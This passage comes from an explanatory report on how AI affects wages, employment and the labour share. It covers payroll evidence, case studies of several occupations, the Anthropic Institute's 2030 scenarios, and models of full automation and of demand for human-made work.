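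Brynjolfsson and colleagues found almost the opposite in the ADP payrolls, where employment fell and base pay barely changed. For young new hires, starting pay after inflation had no obvious relationship with exposure. ADP records what firms actually paid, while Revelio estimates starting wages from several sources. But ADP's figures leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, and the official survey also shows a fall in pay, so the conflict remains unresolved.

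Both results could fit the second prediction, that workers lose ground when machines take over their tasks, since a fall in demand can lower pay or hiring. The first prediction has much less support. Senior workers' starting pay didn't clearly change in the Revelio data. In the ADP data, starting pay grew slightly faster for older new hires in exposed jobs, but pay grew more slowly for workers who stayed at their firms. So far, AI seems to have hurt junior workers more than it has helped senior ones.

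Azar and colleagues also found a cause of lower pay that the bottleneck models leave out. Exposed workers moved directly to another job 29% less often than before, and their decisions to leave became less sensitive to wages, so an employer can pay less without losing as many workers. In the standard model of an employer with this power, the wage is η/(1 + η) of what the worker adds to output, where η measures how strongly the supply of workers responds to pay. If η falls from 4 to 3, the wage falls from 80% to 75% of that amount, a pay cut of about 6% with no change in productivity.

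### Radiologists, software developers and translators

Radiologists, translators and software developers appear in many arguments about AI and jobs because AI is good at their central tasks. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the text of a conference talk, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan said that employment had grown among radiologists and stayed roughly stable among translators, and argued that AI was not replacing software developers.

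Radiologists have adopted AI enthusiastically since 2016, when Hinton advised people to stop training them. Narayanan attributes part of the growth in radiology jobs to higher demand, because demand for a task rises when it becomes faster and cheaper. Radiologists also do much besides reading scans, and new ones need years of training, so the occupation fits the bottleneck account well. But demand for scans might have grown without AI, because older people need more of them.

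**Software developers** are a harder case because the effect on employment depends on age. According to a summary of the ADP data by SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, employment in two exposed occupations stayed fairly stable or grew for older workers but fell for young ones. Narayanan estimated that coding and debugging were about a third of developers' work. If AI makes that third ten times faster, a project takes 70% as long, so each developer completes about 1.43 times as much. By the earlier formula, employment then falls by 16% if the price elasticity of demand is 0.5 and rises by 20% if it is 1.5. Both changes are much smaller than the 90% loss that a tenfold gain in coding speed might suggest.

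After ChatGPT's release, pay grew somewhat faster for developers aged 22 to 25 than for older developers, even though demand for the younger group fell. The difference in pay growth has since shrunk. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that firms may have cut hiring mainly for lower-paid positions, which would raise average pay among the young developers who remained.

Translators have faced strong machine competition the longest. According to Narayanan, AI could translate almost as well as people nearly ten years ago, yet translators' employment has stayed roughly stable. He attributes this to almost unlimited potential demand for translation. But the number of jobs is a poor guide to how translators are doing, because many work freelance, and a fall in demand may reduce their rates or paid hours without ending their careers. If the work becomes correcting machine drafts, more people can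 do it, and Autor and Thompson's framework predicts stable or rising employment with lower pay.

People with the same job title can face different risks from AI. Furman compared two White House offices that hire similar young economists, the Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) and the National Economic Council (NEC). Junior staff at the CEA mostly write analysis, which AI can do. Those at the NEC run meetings, build coalitions and help agencies carry out policies. Furman thinks they are probably safer than even some senior economists at the CEA, a difference that exposure measures are unlikely to capture.

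### Total employment and the labour share

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that output in the nonfarm business sector grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, while hours worked did not change. Since late 2019, hours have grown by 0.4% a year and output per hour by 2.3% a year. Output per hour has grown faster than in the previous business cycle (1.5% a year) but at close to its average rate since 1947 (2.2%).

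In the third quarter of 2026, workers received 52.7% of the sector's output as pay, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The previous low was 52.8%, set one quarter earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Over the year to the third quarter, output per hour grew by 2.4%, while hourly pay grew by only 0.7% after consumer price inflation.

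Task models predict that the labour share falls when work moves from people to machines, but AI's effect is probably too small to explain much of the observed fall. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026, AI could affect 14% of the economy's tasks and that people used it on about a tenth of the work in them. AI therefore performed or assisted with about 1.4% of all work. If it made that work 35–57% more productive, economy-wide productivity rose by 0.3–0.4%. By their formulas, that much AI use would have lowered the labour share by roughly 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points, depending on how much of it replaced workers. The US labour share had also already been falling for decades before ChatGPT.

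AI may have had only small effects on total employment because it isn't used much yet, which implies that the effects will grow as it spreads. Another explanation is that bottlenecks limit the effects, which would stay fairly small even with wide use because people would move to the remaining tasks. The Danish survey supports the bottleneck explanation at the firms it covers, but AI is involved in only 1.4% of work, so national data can't distinguish between the two.

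A third explanation, from Narayanan, is that firms take decades to reorganise around a new technology. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing their steam engines with electric motors. They needed about 40 years to redesign factories around machines with their own power supply. He also found that AI systems had become much more capable over about two years but only slightly more reliable, which makes firms reluctant to let them work alone.

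### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

Korinek and colleagues' model projects what would happen to wages and jobs if AI use grew much faster. It divides workers into two groups. Cognitive occupations, which include office, sales, professional and management jobs, employ 62% of workers. The other group covers all remaining occupations, such as builders and care workers. In the model, AI affects only cognitive tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5.

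Each scenario makes assumptions about how much work AI does by 2030, how much of that replaces people, and how many new tasks appear for them. The changes in GDP and wages below are relative to an economy without AI.

| Outcome in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work done by or with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Part of that work that AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
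| Wages in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, total labour income is only 0.5% higher than without AI, so almost all the gain in output goes to owners of capital, whose income is 81% higher. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP would restore cognitive workers' income and still leave everyone else more than 20% better off. They note that no past response to new technology has involved transfers on this scale.

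#### Why some workers gain and others lose

The same formula gives the wage in both groups:

wage relative to an economy without AI = (D × Y/N)^(1/σ).

Y is the new level of total output divided by the old level, and N is the same ratio for the number of people employed in the group. D is the fraction of demand for the group's work that remains after AI takes over some tasks. When σ is 0.5, the exponent is 2, so the wage changes with the square of the term in brackets.

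The formula is easiest to apply if wages adjust immediately, a case the paper also simulates for the extreme scenario. Output is then 37% above its level without AI. Other occupations keep all their tasks, so D is 1, and their employment grows by about 5%. Their wage is (1.37/1.05)² = 1.70 times what it would have been without AI, because workers such as builders and carers are scarce relative to total output and hard to replace.

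Cognitive workers keep only about 55% of the old demand for their work, and their employment falls by about 1%. Their wage is (0.55 × 1.37/0.99)² = 0.58 times its old path, or 42% below it. Extra output raises demand for them too, but not enough to make up for the lost tasks. Complementarity magnifies both wage changes because, when σ is low, firms barely change how many workers they use in response to wages. Builders' wages must therefore rise a long way before firms use fewer of them, and accountants' wages must fall a long way before firms find work for the rest.

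#### How slow job changes raise unemployment

The main scenarios assume that each year the cognitive wage closes half the gap between its current level and the level at which every cognitive worker would have a job. Until then, firms employ fewer people than want to work at the current wage and lay off the rest.

| Wage adjustment in the extreme scenario | Cognitive wage | Cognitive unemployment |
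|---|---|---|
| Immediate | −42.2% | 2.6% |
| Half the gap each year | −11.5% | 17.9% |
| A tenth of the gap each year | +2.8% | 24.0% |

The people who lose their jobs could become electricians or nurses, but retraining takes time. In the model, a cognitive worker's search for a job in other occupations is 17% as effective as a search for another cognitive job in normal times, and only 4% as effective in the extreme scenario. By 2030, cognitive employment has fallen by about 13% of the labour force. Other occupations have absorbed about five of those 13 percentage points, and the other eight have been added to unemployment. Wages in other occupations rise partly because so few displaced workers can get jobs there. When wages adjust immediately, more people keep their cognitive jobs, and the wage in other occupations rises by 70% instead of 34%.

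The average wage depends more on how fast investors can add capital. In the main version, the capital stock grows by 3% for every 1% rise in its rental price, and the average wage in the extreme scenario is 9.7% above the path without AI. If capital responds only a third as much, the average wage is 9.2% below that path. If capital is available without limit at a constant price, the average wage is 30% above it. These cases cover both sides of the dispute between Barnett and Simon about whether other inputs can keep up with AI.

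#### What the model leaves out

Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030, largely because their model includes no advances in robotics. If robots could do building or care work, wages in other occupations would rise less and displaced office workers would have fewer jobs to move into. The model also leaves out recessions, financial crises and the chance that laid-off workers will spend less and so cause further job losses, as in Citrini Research's scenario.

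In the model, workers within each group are identical, and someone who changes group immediately earns the new group's full wage. In reality, people who lose a job and change occupation often take a large pay cut, so the model probably understates their losses. It also doesn't distinguish junior from senior workers, although the clearest evidence of AI's effects so far concerns the difference between them.

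Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* lists criticisms from economists who reviewed a draft. Some doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all. Some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data. More than one suspected that the model underestimates how much AI could speed up technological progress.

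The public's expectations are closest to the substantial scenario. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults and ran the answers through the model. The median result for 2030 was GDP 8.6% above its path without AI and unemployment of 4.6%. Opinions varied widely, and about 30% of respondents expected AI to save no time even on tasks that suit it.

Nearly all the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027. Korinek told Axios (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*) that the next year or two will show how quickly AI improves and firms adopt it. Other economic shocks could hide the early signs of AI's effects, as interest rates and the pandemic already have in junior hiring.

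## If machines can do every task

The Anthropic Institute's scenarios and the weak-link argument both assume that people keep some of the tasks. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, worked out what happens to wages and growth if machines can do all of them. (Restrepo has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.)

### Two premises

In the model, the amount of a task that gets done is

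X = L + Q/α.

L is human work, Q is the computing power spent on the task, and α is the computing power it takes to replace one unit of human work. If no machine can do the task, α is infinite. The results rest on two premises:

1. For every task, α eventually becomes finite. Restrepo calls this AGI, meaning a recipe for turning compute into any kind of work.
2. The total amount of compute is finite at any moment but grows without limit.

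The first premise makes it possible to replace people but not necessarily worthwhile, since α may be very large. It also covers physical work, because Restrepo treats compute as a bundle of computing power and energy and assumes that computers can control whatever machinery a task needs. The model therefore leaves out the possibility of a robot shortage. To support the second premise, Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computing capacity grew from 10^15 operations a second in 1980 to 10^18 in 2007 and about 10^21 in 2023, and that it could reach 10^54.

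### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Restrepo sorts tasks by what happens to them as the economy grows. A task is a bottleneck if, whenever output grows without limit, either the quantity of the task or the value of one more unit of it also grows without limit. A task is supplementary if output can grow without limit while both stay bounded.

Possible bottlenecks include feeding people, producing energy, advancing science and defending a country. Arts and crafts, hospitality, design, customer support, academic economics and the work of judges may be supplementary. People would regret having less of this work, but the economy could keep growing.

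A bottleneck in this sense does not always cap output. In the two-input economy with σ = 2, output has no ceiling, but human work is still a bottleneck because the wage grows without limit as machine intelligence grows. Every task in an economy with a single finite σ is also a bottleneck.

Modeling supplementary work requires a different production function. Suppose output is X + 2XH/(X + H), where X is machine-made goods and H is live music. If H stays at 1, output keeps growing as long as X does, but another unit of music never adds more than 2 units of output. Suppose a machine needs 1 unit of compute to make a unit of X. If it needs 3 to replace a unit of music, automating music is never worthwhile, and musicians' wages approach 2 as X grows. If it needs only 1.5, machines eventually make music too, and the wage settles at about 1.5.

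### Output and wages

A small economy shows the main results. One worker can do either of two tasks, and output is √(X₁ × X₂). Replacing the worker takes 1 unit of compute in the first task and 4 in the second.

| Compute | Output | Wage | Labour share | Wage if machines could never do the second task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 1 |
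| 16 | 5 | 1 | 20% | 2 |
| 100 | 26 | 1 | 4% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 251 | 1 | 0.4% | 15.8 |

Machines take over the easier task first, and the worker moves to the harder one. The wage then rises with compute until it equals the cost of the 4 units of compute that would replace the worker. At that point machines start on the harder task too, and output becomes

Y = ¼ × (Q + 4),

where Q is now total compute. Before, output depended on compute multiplied by labour. Now the two simply add up, and the worker counts as 4 units of compute however much compute there is.

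Restrepo proves that this happens for any production function with constant returns to scale:

- **Machines end up doing some of every bottleneck task.** An economy could always spread its compute evenly over all tasks, so output must grow at least in proportion to compute. If people alone did a bottleneck task, the value of one more unit of it would keep rising, while the value of compute in other uses would not. Sooner or later it would pay to move some compute to that task.
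- **Wages stop at the cost of the compute that would replace the worker.** For each kind of worker, that is the compute needed for the hardest task to automate that the worker can do. People doing supplementary work that machines leave alone earn less than this, because otherwise it would pay to automate the work.
- **The labour share goes to zero.** Wages have a ceiling and output does not.

### Why comparative advantage doesn't raise wages

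Economists often answer fears of full automation with David Ricardo's theory of trade, under which even a country that is worse at everything gains by specialising in what it is least bad at. By the same reasoning, people could gain by trading with machines.

At 100 units of compute, the worker in the example specialises, spending all day on the harder task, where machines are least efficient. But the best plan requires 52 units of the easier task and 13 of the harder one, and the worker can supply only one of the 13. Machines make the other 12, and their cost sets the price of all 13. If only the worker did the harder task, output would be 10 instead of 26. Comparative advantage explains which job people would do and why it would pay something, but it does not make the pay grow.

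### What happens to the average wage

Restrepo also shows that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AI. Suppose a small, representative group moved to a zone without AI and worked in the old way. They would produce as much per person as before. If they earned less than that outside the zone, moving would raise total output. But a competitive economy already maximizes output, so they must earn at least that much. In the example, the wage ends at 1, twice what the worker earned without any compute.

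This guarantee is limited because its starting point is an economy with no compute, whereas today's wages already benefit from computers. Suppose nobody finds a way to automate the harder task until compute has reached 100. By then the wage has risen to 5. As soon as someone finds one, the wage drops to 1 and output jumps from 10 to 26. Average wages could therefore end up above or below today's.

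Restrepo distinguishes two routes to full automation. If methods for automating tasks exist early and compute is scarce, firms automate gradually, and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful and firms are waiting for methods, wages move in jumps, and automating the last task a group of workers can do always cuts their pay.

The zone argument also assumes that labour and compute are the only scarce inputs. A zone without AI would have to compete with the rest of the economy for land and energy, so Barnett's worry about wages applies again. Restrepo replies that AGI would help expand those supplies, and that wages and land rents together would still rise. That total could rise even if wages fell, which would leave workers who own no land worse off.

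### How fast the economy would grow

In the basic model, output grows as fast as compute. Restrepo then lets machines do scientific research, which makes all compute more productive, and growth becomes

g_Y = g_Q × (1 + 1/β).

Here g_Q is the growth rate of compute, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If compute grows by 30% a year and β is 3, output grows by 40% a year.

Growth in Restrepo's model is fast but never explodes, because compute grows at a rate set outside the model. Growth can explode in Jones and Tonetti's model because extra output is invested in more machines. Restrepo's result is therefore weak evidence on whether an explosion is likely.

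### Machines that learn from production

In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia model machines that learn each task from data, and doing a task produces more data about it. They do not assume that machines will be able to do everything. The result depends on σ and on η, which measures how strongly additional data raises a machine's productivity.

If σ is no higher than 1/η, machines end up doing almost every task. With η at 0.5, this holds for any σ up to 2, which includes every case where tasks are gross complements. Because the tasks depend on one another, the economy has to keep producing the ones machines are worst at, which generates the data machines need to learn them. If σ is above 1/η, capital can concentrate in the tasks that already have plenty of data, and people may keep the others permanently. Even then, machines take over every task in the long run if data from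 one task helps with others and chains of such links connect all the tasks.

Wages rise and then stagnate in the economy that automates fully, but they grow without limit in the one where people keep some tasks. In simpler models, where machines' abilities are fixed, weak links (a lower σ) raise wages. But when machines learn from production, a lower σ helps them learn the tasks that people still do, which holds wages down in the long run.

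Full automation is slow if the capital stock is fixed, because the share of tasks left to people eventually shrinks only as a power of time. For example, if the share shrank in proportion to 1/t and reached 10% in year 10, it would not reach 1% until year 100. When Farboodi and colleagues let firms add capital, output grows without limit within a finite time, but long-run wages still stagnate.

### A wage ceiling in dollars

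Restrepo's result gives a dollar figure if we know how much compute would replace a worker and what that compute costs. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 10^15 at the 16-bit precision common in AI. In mid-October, H100s actually rented for $2.74 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

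| Operations a second to match a brain | H100 chips | Highest hourly wage | Highest pay for a 2,000-hour year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 1 | $2.74 | $5,480 |
| 10^16 | 10 | $27 | $55,000 |
| 10^18 | 1,000 | $2,740 | $5.5 million |

At 10^16 the ceiling is close to the $30 an hour that the average US construction worker earned in 2023, and at 10^18 it is about 90 times that wage. The chip price matters much less. EconoTimes put the median advertised price at $3.53, and Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing* lists the chip at $4.50.

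The brain estimate is too weak to support any wage forecast, because nobody knows how much of what happens in a brain a computer would have to reproduce. Restrepo gives the range as 10^16 to 10^18 in one passage and 10^15 to 10^18 in another, so the table includes 10^15. The range comes from reports published in 2008 and 2020.

A machine also doesn't have to copy a brain to do the brain's work. According to Epoch AI, by mid-2026 a model could answer a PhD-level science question for 0.04 cents. If a scientist takes 15 minutes to answer the same question, running a 10^16 FLOP/s brain for that long would cost about $7, or 17,000 times as much. For tasks like this, the ceiling is far below every figure in the table. The ceiling may be high for work that machines do badly, and a worker's ceiling depends on the task they can do that is hardest to automate.

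The ceiling also moves with the price of compute. The index in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* fell from $6.62 in the second half of 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026. This contradicts the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who said in a 2026 conversation with Imas and the economist Philip Trammell that an H100 cost more to rent than three years earlier. Contract prices did rise by about 40% between October 2025 and April 2026.

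The same brain estimate gives a rough date for the fall in the labour share. In the model, once machines can do everything, labour's share of income cannot exceed human brainpower's share of all computing power. If each brain performs 10^16 operations, eight billion brains perform about 80,000 times the 10^21 that machines could in 2023. If machine capacity grew 3.3-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimated for AI chips, it would match all human brains in about 2032, and labour would then get at most half of all income. If each brain performs 10^18 operations, the match would come in about 2036. Epoch's newer figures suggest slower growth, which would make both dates later.

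### Goods that people want other people to make

Restrepo's first premise fails if customers want something made by a person, because no amount of compute can supply that. Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, expects work of this kind to remain a substantial part of the economy. Imas starts with farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today. Food became cheap, and people spent the savings on other things. Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri attribute more than 75% of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes and the rest to changes in relative prices.

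As AI makes ordinary goods cheap, Imas expects spending to move to what he calls the relational sector, where a person's involvement is part of what the customer pays for. It includes teaching, nursing, therapy, hospitality and crafts. He offers several kinds of evidence:

- **Spending by income.** In 2022, the richest fifth of US households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth. The ratio was much larger for categories such as restaurant meals, entertainment and education.
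- **Exclusivity.** In experiments by Imas and Kristof Madarasz, people were willing to pay about twice as much for a product after learning that others, chosen at random, could not have it.
- **Art prints.** With Graelin Mandel, Imas found that a print made by a person was worth 44% more when it was the only copy, while one made by AI was worth 21% more.

His business example is Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided this had been a mistake and hired more baristas for each store.

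Imas told Patel that the number of copies made no difference to the value of the AI prints, which doesn't match the 21% in the essay. Either way, the experiment shows that buyers value human work in a print, but not how much they would pay for a human teacher if a machine taught better. Imas acknowledged to Patel that nobody has collected data on how much people would pay to keep a person in each kind of job.

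Imas does not claim that the labour share will hold up, only that it won't fall to zero. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay by Trammell, shows how little it would take for the share to rise. Suppose people's satisfaction is

u = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L)),

where K is machine-made goods, L is human-made goods and N is the most satisfaction machine-made goods can give. If L stays at 1, and prices reflect what one more unit of each good is worth, the labour share depends on whether N grows:

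| Machine-made goods K | Labour share if N stays at 1 | Labour share if N grows as fast as K |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 92% | 17% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 9% |
| 100 | 100% | 1% |

In the middle column, people have all the machine-made goods they want and spend nearly all their money on goods and services provided by other people. In the last column, new products keep machine-made goods worth buying.

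Trammell considers the last column more likely. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have reasoned that people would one day have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their income on singers. But new goods such as cars and telephones appeared, and people still spend almost none of their income on singers. Coca-Cola Original's share of US soda sales likewise fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% as other drinks multiplied. Human-made goods also take time to enjoy. If machine-made entertainment became good enough, people might not spend an evening at a human concert even if the ticket were free.

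Imas answers that factories displaced craftsmen because most households could afford only the cheaper version, and that demand for human work should return once basic goods are cheap. In a comment under the essay, Trammell replied that the rich have spent more than the poor on human performance since the Dark Ages. Society has since become hundreds of times richer, but the share it spends on performers is still close to zero. The spending habits of today's rich are therefore weak evidence of how everyone would spend in a richer future with new things to buy. Trammell's reply is convincing for performers. Teaching and nursing are harder to judge. They have kept their workers, but so far no machine has been able to do the whole job.

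Restrepo answers that enough compute can make up for the missing human touch. He argues that few patients would insist on a human therapist if an AI system matched the best in the world, knew the patient perfectly, never tired and was always available. In the model, a taste for human contact then just means a large α, which gives therapists a high wage ceiling. But therapy is a favourable example for Restrepo, since the patient wants to get better and may not mind who helps. People who pay to watch the chess champion Magnus Carlsen want to see him play, and would not accept a stronger computer as a substitute.

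Restrepo accepts that people may keep doing live performance and hospitality work because it is costly to automate and growth doesn't depend on it. He expects such work to offer stable jobs without rising wages. But if nothing could replace a human performance at any cost, its price could rise along with incomes, and so could performers' pay. Whether that happens depends on Trammell's question about new machine-made goods.

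### The loss of being needed

Restrepo ends by noting that workers would lose their importance to the economy, a loss that wages don't measure. If half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in the AGI economy nobody would miss their work. In *Replaceable but Employed*, Gans (2026) finds that this loss can begin before a machine replaces anyone.

In the model, workers care about producing something useful and about the difference they personally make. A machine that could do the task reduces that difference, even if no firm uses it, but doesn't make the work less useful. Suppose a worker would want $30 an hour for a job in which they made no personal difference, but accepts $25 for this one because they do. Running a machine would cost $26 an hour, so the firm keeps the worker. If the machine's existence removes $4 worth of the satisfaction of making a difference,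 the worker wants $29, and the machine becomes cheaper. If a contract fixes the wage at the old level, the worker bears the loss instead, up to the point where another job would be better.

The machine's developer can also profit from the loss. It can charge the firm up to $3 an hour on top of the $26, because the alternative is now a worker who costs $29. If it charges the full $3, the firm is $4 an hour worse off than before the invention and the developer is $3 better off, so society loses $1 an hour overall. Gans finds that this gives developers another reason to automate tasks that workers find meaningful, even when those tasks pay less.
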